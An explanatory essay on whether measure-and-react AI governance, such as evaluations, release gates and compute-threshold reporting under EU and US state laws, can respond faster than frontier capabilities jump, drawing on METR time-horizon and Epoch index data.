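# Can monitoring-based AI governance respond faster than capabilities jump?

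## How measure-and-react governance works, and why it might be too slow

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and voluntary commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. For the most capable systems, much of it relies on monitoring. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, report large training runs and collect accounts of accidents and misuse. If something alarming turns up, the company or a government is supposed to act. The advantage of this monitoring-based governance is that nobody has to guess in advance which models will turn out dangerous. Its weakness is that days or months pass between when a model becomes able to do something harmful and when any reaction takes effect, and people can use the ability in the meantime.

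### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce for governments, divides the development of such a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. They then pretrain the model by feeding it huge quantities of text, images and other material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This yields a base model with broad knowledge. Next, they fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this training with tests until the results satisfy them.

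The developer then joins the model to other software, such as a chat interface, content filters, web access and tools that let it carry out tasks over many steps. Deployment is often internal at first, meaning that the company's own staff use the model, sometimes long before the public can. The company can release the model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which it can later restrict or withdraw, or it can publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Updates after release usually build on the existing model rather than repeat the pretraining.

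Models gain abilities at several stages of development and use, which makes them harder to govern. Fine-tuning, better tools or more computation at the time of use can make the same base model a good deal more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, these gains after pretraining made up a growing share of progress during 2025. A test on release day therefore measures the model partway through its development. Staff may already have worked with it for weeks, and an update the following month can change what it can do.

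### Rules that wait for a finding, and rules that don't

Some rules apply regardless of what a test would show. A government can ban a use outright or require a licence to train a certain kind of model. It can also slow development across the board, for instance by limiting the supply of chips or imposing a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for a given purpose, such as building its successor. These rules don't depend on somebody noticing a dangerous ability in time, but they restrain harmless models along with dangerous ones.

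Real policies mix the approaches, and the release gate is probably the most important mixture. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they plan to handle severe risks. Many of the promises in them are if-then commitments, which say what step the company will take if a model shows a given ability. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared at the end of 2025, Meta promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and to stop developing one that reached "critical". OpenAI promised to halt further development at its own critical level until its safeguards and security met a matching standard.

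Such a policy is a form of monitoring-based governance because a measurement triggers it. But the model stays off the market until somebody has tested it, much as it would under a licence. Slow testing therefore costs the developer sales, rather than exposing the public to risk as it would if the model were already released.

A release gate, though, has no effect on internal deployment, or on an ability that comes with a later update, unless the update must also pass the gate. It also lets through any model whose dangerous ability testers fail to find. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) is among the firmest rejections of after-the-fact governance, and proposes gates that automatically halt a release when a model breaches a preset limit. Even this scheme needs someone to detect the breach, and it includes monitoring after release.

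### Five delays

The response loop is the chain that runs from measuring a model, through reporting and deciding, to an action that changes what happens. Its total delay, counted from the moment a capability exists to the moment an action takes effect, is the response time. Five delays add up to it:

1. **Waiting.** The capability exists, but the next measurement has not begun.
2. **Measuring.** Testers run their evaluations and work out what the results mean.
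3. **Reporting.** They get the finding to someone with the power to act on it.
4. **Deciding.** That person or body chooses what to do.
5. **Acting.** Engineers or officials carry out the decision, and the delay lasts until it bites: a new safeguard is running, say, or users have lost access.

The delay between a capability's appearance and the next measurement is easy to overlook because nobody is doing anything during it. If testers measure every *P* days, this delay ranges from almost zero to almost *P* days, depending on when the capability appears. If the capability is equally likely to appear at any moment between measurements, the average delay is *P*/2 days.

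That assumes the test finds the capability on the first attempt. Suppose instead that each round finds it with probability *q*, independently of earlier rounds. Testers then need an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* extra rounds, each adding *P* days, so the average wait becomes *P*/2 + *P*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *q* is 1/2, the average wait is 1.5*P* instead of 0.5*P*. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a test that misses a capability once will probably miss it again.

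Of all the delays, deciding is the one people can shorten most by preparing in advance. A company that adopts an if-then commitment tries to do this by making most of the decision before it has a finding. Where no rule exists, someone may first have to write one. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems, as Bengio and colleagues point out, improve significantly from month to month.

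The measured response time also depends on what counts as a response. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about AI-driven robots, measures three separate lags: until officials can see the effects of deployment, until institutions respond, and until support reaches the people affected. Liu counts the start of a formal regulatory review as a response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. That standard is too lenient here, because harm can continue for as long as the review stays open. Liu also cautions that regulators may react quickly to every deployment they can see and still be far behind if they see only a small share.

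The response time has to beat the time to harm, which is the interval from the moment a capability exists to the first serious harm it makes possible. Monitoring can prevent that harm only if

response time < time to harm.

Both times are measured in days from the same starting point, which makes this version of the worry easier to check than most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), for example, describes a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, which widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. The paper concedes that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety.

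An example with invented round numbers illustrates the condition. Testers examine a model every 60 days, so a new capability may wait up to 60 days for the next test. Measuring then takes 20 days, reporting 5, deciding 15 and acting 10, for a total of 50. The response therefore takes between 50 and 110 days, with an average of 80. If the time to harm is 90 days, the average response finishes ten days early, but a response is in time only when the wait is shorter than 40 days, which happens in two cases out of three. Testing every 30 days would fix this, because the slowest response would then take 80 days. If the time to harm is only 45 days, no testing schedule is enough, because even with continuous testing, measuring, reporting, deciding and acting still take 50 days.

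### An older worry about technology

People worried about governance falling behind technology long before large AI models existed. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify the effort. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). One of his examples was the car, whose design and use would have been simple to change in 1908, when no one could have predicted its eventual effect on the air.

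Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect Collingridge's remedies, which largely concern delay. Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover and fix quickly and at little cost. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, because these make correction slow and expensive. Frontier AI shares at least the heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure.

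Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, a 2011 collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, gives the example of privacy rules. Lawmakers write them for the information technology of the time, and the wording no longer fits once the technology changes. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, credits the writer Larry Downes with the best account of the problem, which is that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

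Collingridge's dilemma is worth distinguishing from the pacing problem, although Thierer regards it as more or less a restatement of that problem with greater stress on its social causes. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it might still not know what to forbid.

AI seems to bring both difficulties at once. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is mainly about knowledge: policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI development, also complains that political institutions are slow. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

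Monitoring-based governance partly addresses the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law. Legislators write a rule once and measurements determine when it applies, so each new model does not need a new law. Governance must still keep up with capabilities, but whether it does now depends largely on how quickly measurements lead to action rather than how quickly legislators write laws.

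Regulators who move slowly do not always fail. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Regulators often started late and caught up. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers built in redundant layers of protection so that safety did not depend on reacting to a disaster.

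In the article, however, catching up counts as success only where the environment is forgiving enough not to collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage. The article also lists risks from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among the kinds that societies have handled badly, and that phrase fairly describes general-purpose AI.

### The argument that reacting is too slow

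Breaking the general worry into premises makes it testable. Here, a jump is a gain between two successive measurements that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts for that interval.

1. Capabilities can jump between measurements.
2. The signals that people watch do not give earlier warning.
3. The response loop takes longer than the harm does.
4. The harm cannot be undone.

If all four conditions hold for some kind of harm, monitoring will fail to prevent it and no later correction will repair the damage. The argument needs all four. If capabilities rise steadily instead of jumping, testers can see a dangerous level approaching and set their trigger below it. This warning margin gives them a head start whose length depends on how fast the capability is rising. If capabilities jump but something else gives warning, such as an unusually large training run or a string of minor incidents,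 people can begin to respond before any test confirms the danger. Even without a warning, a fast enough loop could still finish before the harm occurs. And if the loop is slow but the damage is reparable, society can tolerate some harm and repair it afterwards, as it did with cars.

This argument goes further than Collingridge's dilemma, in which society loses control of a technology over years as industries and habits form around it. The four premises don't require that entrenchment. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the power to withdraw the model that same day, before any business depends on it.

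The premises can also be true of one harm and false of another. If criminals use a company's chat service for fraud, the company can close their accounts, and a court may recover some of the victims' money. But nobody can undo the release of a pathogen that has begun to spread. Whether reacting is too slow therefore depends on the harm, and we may learn little about one danger from evidence about another.

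The premises are also not independent. Some laws rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. If a jump comes from a technique that uses computation when the model is used, not during training, the training total will not reflect it, and the same technique will make both the first and second premises true. Multiplying the four premises' separate probabilities would then underestimate the chance that all four are true.

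## How fast capabilities rise, and what counts as a jump

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on what the earlier trend predicted. Testing the first premise, that capabilities can jump between measurements, therefore requires a scale of capability, a trend on that scale and some idea of the error in both. Most of the discussion uses two scales. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks models can do. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into one index.

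### Measuring a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs and serves as a measure of difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the number comes from. METR hires software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on self-contained tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. A model then tries every task about six times, using tools and working over many steps, and each attempt either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task. METR (2026) gives the formula:

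*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and METR fits *h* and β separately to each model's results. The formula can be rearranged to give the odds of success as (*h*/*t*)^β. The odds are even when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. For example, a model with *h* = 2 hours and β = 1 has odds of 4 to 1 on a half-hour task (an 80% chance of success) and 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task (20%).

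"Half the time" is an average over tasks, and a model's success rate can vary a lot from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 METR reported that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It repeated the analysis in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found faster growth since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161), or roughly a sevenfold increase each year. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. These figures depend on the choice of tasks, as the old set had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023.

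The trend in time horizons is more robust than the estimates for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens every task by the same factor shifts all the models' horizons together, so their growth rate stays the same.

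METR has since extended the measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

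The writer Ramez Naam makes a sharper criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

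That is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of how much office work AI can take over. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, which makes hacking similar to the automatically checkable tasks on which AI has improved fastest.

### Four things people call a jump

Sometimes "jump" describes a steep but steady trend. In METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of more than five hours. Doubling every five months is enough to produce this ninetyfold increase, which would look like a sudden leap to anyone who compared only those two models. A steady trend like this leaves room for a warning margin.

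A true break from trend is a bigger problem, because the rate of progress changes and forecasts based on the old rate start to go wrong. The best-documented example is the arrival in autumn 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on how often outsiders see new models. A developer improves its models more or less continuously but releases them only occasionally. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines that Anthropic alone is still advancing and holds a far stronger model. It could release the model all at once on New Year's Day or release a hundred small upgrades leading up to it, and would end up with the same model on the same day either way. On a chart that counts how often a new model takes first place, the single release looks like a slowdown and the series of upgrades looks like an unprecedented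 burst of progress. On a chart of scores, the single release would look like the jump. More frequent tests would smooth out that jump, but only if the testers had access to unreleased models.

Finally, a small gain in reliability on each step can make a model able to do a whole task. Suppose a job takes fifty steps in a row and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish the job in about 8% of attempts (0.95^50). If its reliability on each step rises to 99%, it will finish 61% of the time. Someone who tests only the complete job will see a nearly useless model become useful, though its reliability on each step rose by only four percentage points.

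METR's results appear to include examples of this threshold effect. On one machine-learning research task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and its successor, Opus 4.6, passed every attempt. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Some of the suddenness may come from the small number of attempts. A model that would succeed one time in four still has a 10% chance of failing eight times in a row, so a score of zero can hide some ability. Even so, a general index that rises slowly gives little warning of which task will become possible next, whereas tests of a task's separate steps might give that warning.

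### The break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Epoch assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. It then looks for the values that best explain all the scores together, from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. The units are a convention. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

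Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this index in April alongside three other measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve can always fit past data closely, they judged the curves on prediction. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecast for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

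On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for, but WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines on individual measures, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up suddenly.

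By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rate of progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the models before them. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Epoch's fitted line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for earlier models at about 132.6. That initial step of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

Progress since then looks surprisingly regular. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, and all scored within about 2.2 points of the trend line, which is eight weeks of progress. They are close to the line partly because Epoch fitted it to those same models. Still, a large jump in a public release would have stood out.

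A forecast made before these results supports the same conclusion. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour time horizon by August. Companies scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he saw no very large jumps.

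### One release, counted in days of trend

A single release shows how hard it is to tell a jump from noise. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. Lewis gives their time horizons as 293 and 719 minutes, after a correction METR made in March 2026. That is a 2.45-fold increase, or about 1.3 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, an increase of that size would take 170 days rather than 73.

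The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Days of trend in 73 days |
|---|---|
| Horizons of 293 and 719 minutes, doubling every 131 days | 170 |
| Same horizons, doubling every 107 to 161 days | 139 to 208 |
| Same horizons, doubling every 89 days (the trend since 2024) | 115 |
| Opus 4.6 at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours | 15 |
| Opus 4.6 at the top of its confidence interval, 66 hours | 490 |
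| Opus 4.6 scored on METR's private tasks only | 73 |
| ECI, 14 points a year | 130 |

The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test set has few very long tasks and that researchers often guessed how long humans would take on them. Taken alone, the interval is compatible with anything from almost no progress to more than a year's worth. But it probably overstates the uncertainty in comparing the two models, because both took mostly the same tests and a badly timed task would tend to distort both results in the same direction.

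On private tasks alone, meaning those whose text and solutions METR has never published, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' results change by only 5–10%, so the table leaves Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes. The gain then matches the trend exactly, and changing the Opus 4.5 figure by 10% either way makes the gain equal to between 55 and 93 days of progress at the trend rate. METR traced the difference almost entirely to a handful of public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. But because those few tasks make an ordinary release look like a jump, it is unwise to put much weight on the larger figure.

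On the ECI, Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 and Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap, so the improvement looks real. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached 155.07 in December, so Anthropic had caught up with the frontier rather than moved it. The capability seemed to arrive all at once to anyone watching only Anthropic, even though a regulator watching the whole industry would already have seen it in GPT-5.2 Pro.

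### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, 61 days after Opus 4.6, is a stronger candidate for a jump. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from public and internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Opus 4.6, a gain that would have taken about six months at the earlier rate of nearly 16 points a year.

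Anthropic also estimated that the trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. Moving the starting point by one model more than doubles the estimate, so it rests on very little data. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, returned to the old trend, which suggests that the steepening came from one exceptional model rather than a lasting change of pace. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI.

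Outside measurements cannot settle whether Mythos Preview was a jump. When METR added the model to its results in May, it warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks had become too easy for the strongest models. Epoch's September table leaves the model out, so the smooth run of thirteen record-setting models omits the likeliest jump since 2024. The omission may be related to Anthropic's decision not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. If developers hold back the models that alarm them most, a chart of public releases will look smoother than progress inside the companies.

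Progress there may also be faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put it at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment.

### Emergent abilities and the history of technology

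An earlier dispute was about jumps between small and large models rather than jumps over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its examples included arithmetic problems on which models did hardly better than chance up to a certain size and then improved abruptly. If abilities generally appeared this way, testing current models would be of little help in predicting what later ones could do.

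Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the abruptness came mostly from the scoring. A five-digit sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the score is roughly the accuracy on one digit raised to the fifth power. That score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. When they rescored the same answers with partial credit, much of the abruptness disappeared.

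Later research partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models did no better than chance on some tasks until they became good enough at predicting text, even with smoother scoring. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from the results of weaker models.

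The jump came from an all-or-nothing score, which is only partly reassuring for governance because real-world effects are often all-or-nothing too. Malicious code that is 90% correct may do nothing, while the finished version may take down a hospital's computers. But if the underlying skill rises smoothly, testers who give partial credit can anticipate the finished version. Threshold effects are therefore a reason to change what people measure, as well as how often they measure it.

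The history of technology gives a rough idea of how common large jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (Katja Grace, 2020) summarises a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in nearly forty technological trends. The group measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress, much like the days of trend above. It found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress at once. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight.

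Those ten cases show that an expert could be right about a trend for decades and then suddenly be wrong by a huge margin. They don't give a reliable estimate of how often jumps happen, because the group deliberately looked for technologies that people suspected of jumping. They also don't show how often AI will jump by a few months' worth of progress. Jumps of that size could be enough to outpace a monitoring-based response, but they would be too small to appear in a survey of jumps worth a century of progress.

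### Does capability have a scale at all?

Lewis raises a more basic objection. To call one gain bigger than another, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks can rank models, but they don't measure how much better one model is than another. A student who gets six questions right, for example, is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

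Opus 4.6's time horizon was 426 minutes longer than that of Opus 4.5, which was 293 minutes. Measured in minutes, this single update was a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Counting doublings avoids this absurd result, but it assumes that every doubling is equally hard.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

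Lewis suspects that the 2024 break may be partly an illusion. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the same real improvement produces a larger rise in measured capability. Similarly, METR's trend bends at about the point where its tasks change from very short software actions to longer projects. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon share a distortion, so their agreement is not independent evidence of a real break. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such change in its makeup, shows no bend. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive.

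Fithian's result lends some support to the idea that an uneven scale explains the acceleration. METR estimates a time horizon of about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so models crossed most of the range where extra length adds little difficulty just as the trend steepened. But growth did not slow down afterwards. Over the following year the best horizon rose from around one hour to around twelve, on tasks where extra length does make the work harder. An uneven scale probably explains some of the acceleration, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it.

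Some monitoring doesn't need a proper scale. A company that promises to act once a model can carry out a particular attack only has to find out whether the model can do so. Setting a warning margin is harder, because the company must guess how long a model will take to get from the trigger to the level the company fears. If the trigger is one doubling of the time horizon below that level, the trend since 2023 implies 131 days of warning, and the trend since 2024 implies 89. But a single release could cross the whole margin, since the central estimate for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings.

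## Compute reporting and the gains it misses

If one release can cross the whole warning margin, regulators need a sign that comes before the release. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a large training run were a reliable sign of a coming jump, the argument's second premise, that the signals people watch give no earlier warning, would be false.

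### Why regulators count operations

Operations are much easier to measure than danger. For a common type of language model, the amount of training compute, *C*, is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A developer can also work from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and allow an error of 30%. By comparison, METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of twelve.

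Developers also know the compute figure early, because a training run that uses 100,000 chips for months has to be planned. Compute has some connection with capability. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the models have steadily improved.

Construction can give an even earlier hint. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a very large power plant takes two to three years. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five years to build. These times can shrink, though. Elon Musk's xAI finished Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

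### The calendar of a large run

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, starting on 1 March 2027. The date is invented, but the chip speed and the assumption that chips reach half of it come from the Commission's worked examples.

| Date | Event | Days before pretraining ends |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to March 2026 | Builders start the data centre, at the usual pace | 482 to 847 |
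| 30 October 2026 | Builders start the data centre, at the pace of Colossus | 239 |
| 1 February 2027 | The developer settles how much compute to use | 145 |
| 15 February 2027 | Last day to notify the European Commission | 131 |
| 1 March 2027 | Pretraining starts | 117 |
| 3 March 2027 | The total passes 10^25 operations | 115 |
| 24 March 2027 | The total passes 10^26 operations | 94 |
| 26 June 2027 | Pretraining ends | 0 |

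A notice four months before the model is finished can remove the wait for the next test. In the earlier example, where testers measured every 60 days and the remaining stages took 50, the response took up to 110 days. Testers who knew the finishing date could start testing that day and cut the response to 50 days. The notice can't shorten the other stages much, since it contains a compute figure and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. However, partly trained versions do exist during the run, and some may already be dangerous.

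Data centre construction gives an earlier but less specific warning. A new data centre shows that a company will have more chips, but not what it will use them for. Epoch AI points out that a company can also enlarge its training runs for a year or two without new construction, by moving chips from other work.

### What the laws require

The United States was the first to try advance notice, through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations, share safety test results, and report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, which came out the following month, so the order never covered a notable model that the public could use.

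The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

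Because the requirement covers learning in advance, the two-week notice period can begin before the main run starts, when the European Commission says providers should estimate the total compute. If the period began only when the count passed 10^25, the deadline in the example would be 17 March, 101 days before the end of the run. But with a million chips, the whole run would take less than twelve days, and under that rule the notice could arrive after the model was finished.

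These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that the Act may apply even to models they never release.

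California's statute on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model, and developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. These duties don't require a company to announce a large training run before starting it.

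New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment adopted California's approach to defining frontier models. Both states therefore use compute to decide which companies the law covers. Among the laws now in place in New York, California and the EU, only the EU's uses compute as an early warning.

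### Gains that need no new run

The table gives one invented example for each of the main kinds of gain after pretraining. It assumes H100 chips that run at half their top speed and rent for $2 an hour.

| Source of gain | Example | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A model with 70 billion parameters learns from 100 million tokens | 1.5 hours on 16 chips | About $50 |
| Reinforcement learning | A developer spends a tenth of the compute of the run above | 12 days on 100,000 chips | About $56 million |
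| Tools and agent software | A small team writes a program that lets a model use a web browser | Days or weeks | Salaries |
| More computation at the time of use | A user makes 50 attempts at a task, at $1 each | Minutes or hours | $50 |
| Distillation | A model with 8 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens written by a larger one | 27 hours on 100 chips | About $5,400, plus the cost of writing the text |

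Fine-tuning by the original developer adds to the compute count in both Europe and California. But a frontier model has usually passed the threshold long before then, on the third day of pretraining in the example above, and there is no second threshold. The European Commission treats everything the developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep assessing the risks throughout, but it doesn't have to send a new notice each time the model improves.

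Under the Commission's rule, a different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. For a model of a given size, compute is proportional to the amount of data, so a modifier would reach the one-third limit by retraining on roughly a third as much text as the original developer used. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the table had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need 5 trillion, 50,000 times as many as in the example.

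The Commission admits that few modifications may currently be that large and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It argues that a modification of this size will change a model enough to justify new duties. That is surely right, but a much smaller modification can also change the risk, for instance by removing a model's safeguards, which doesn't require teaching it anything new.

Reinforcement learning is the gain on this list that compute rules are best able to capture, because developers now do it on a large scale and both Europe and California include it in their compute counts. But the European count leaves out the separate models that developers train to grade the answers, as well as experiments that help only by teaching researchers a better method. A discovery that makes training far more efficient therefore adds nothing to the total.

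Tools and agent software involve no training, so they leave the compute count unchanged. SB 53 counts only computing power, but California once considered a wider definition. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, describes a category of "post-training modification" that included giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software.

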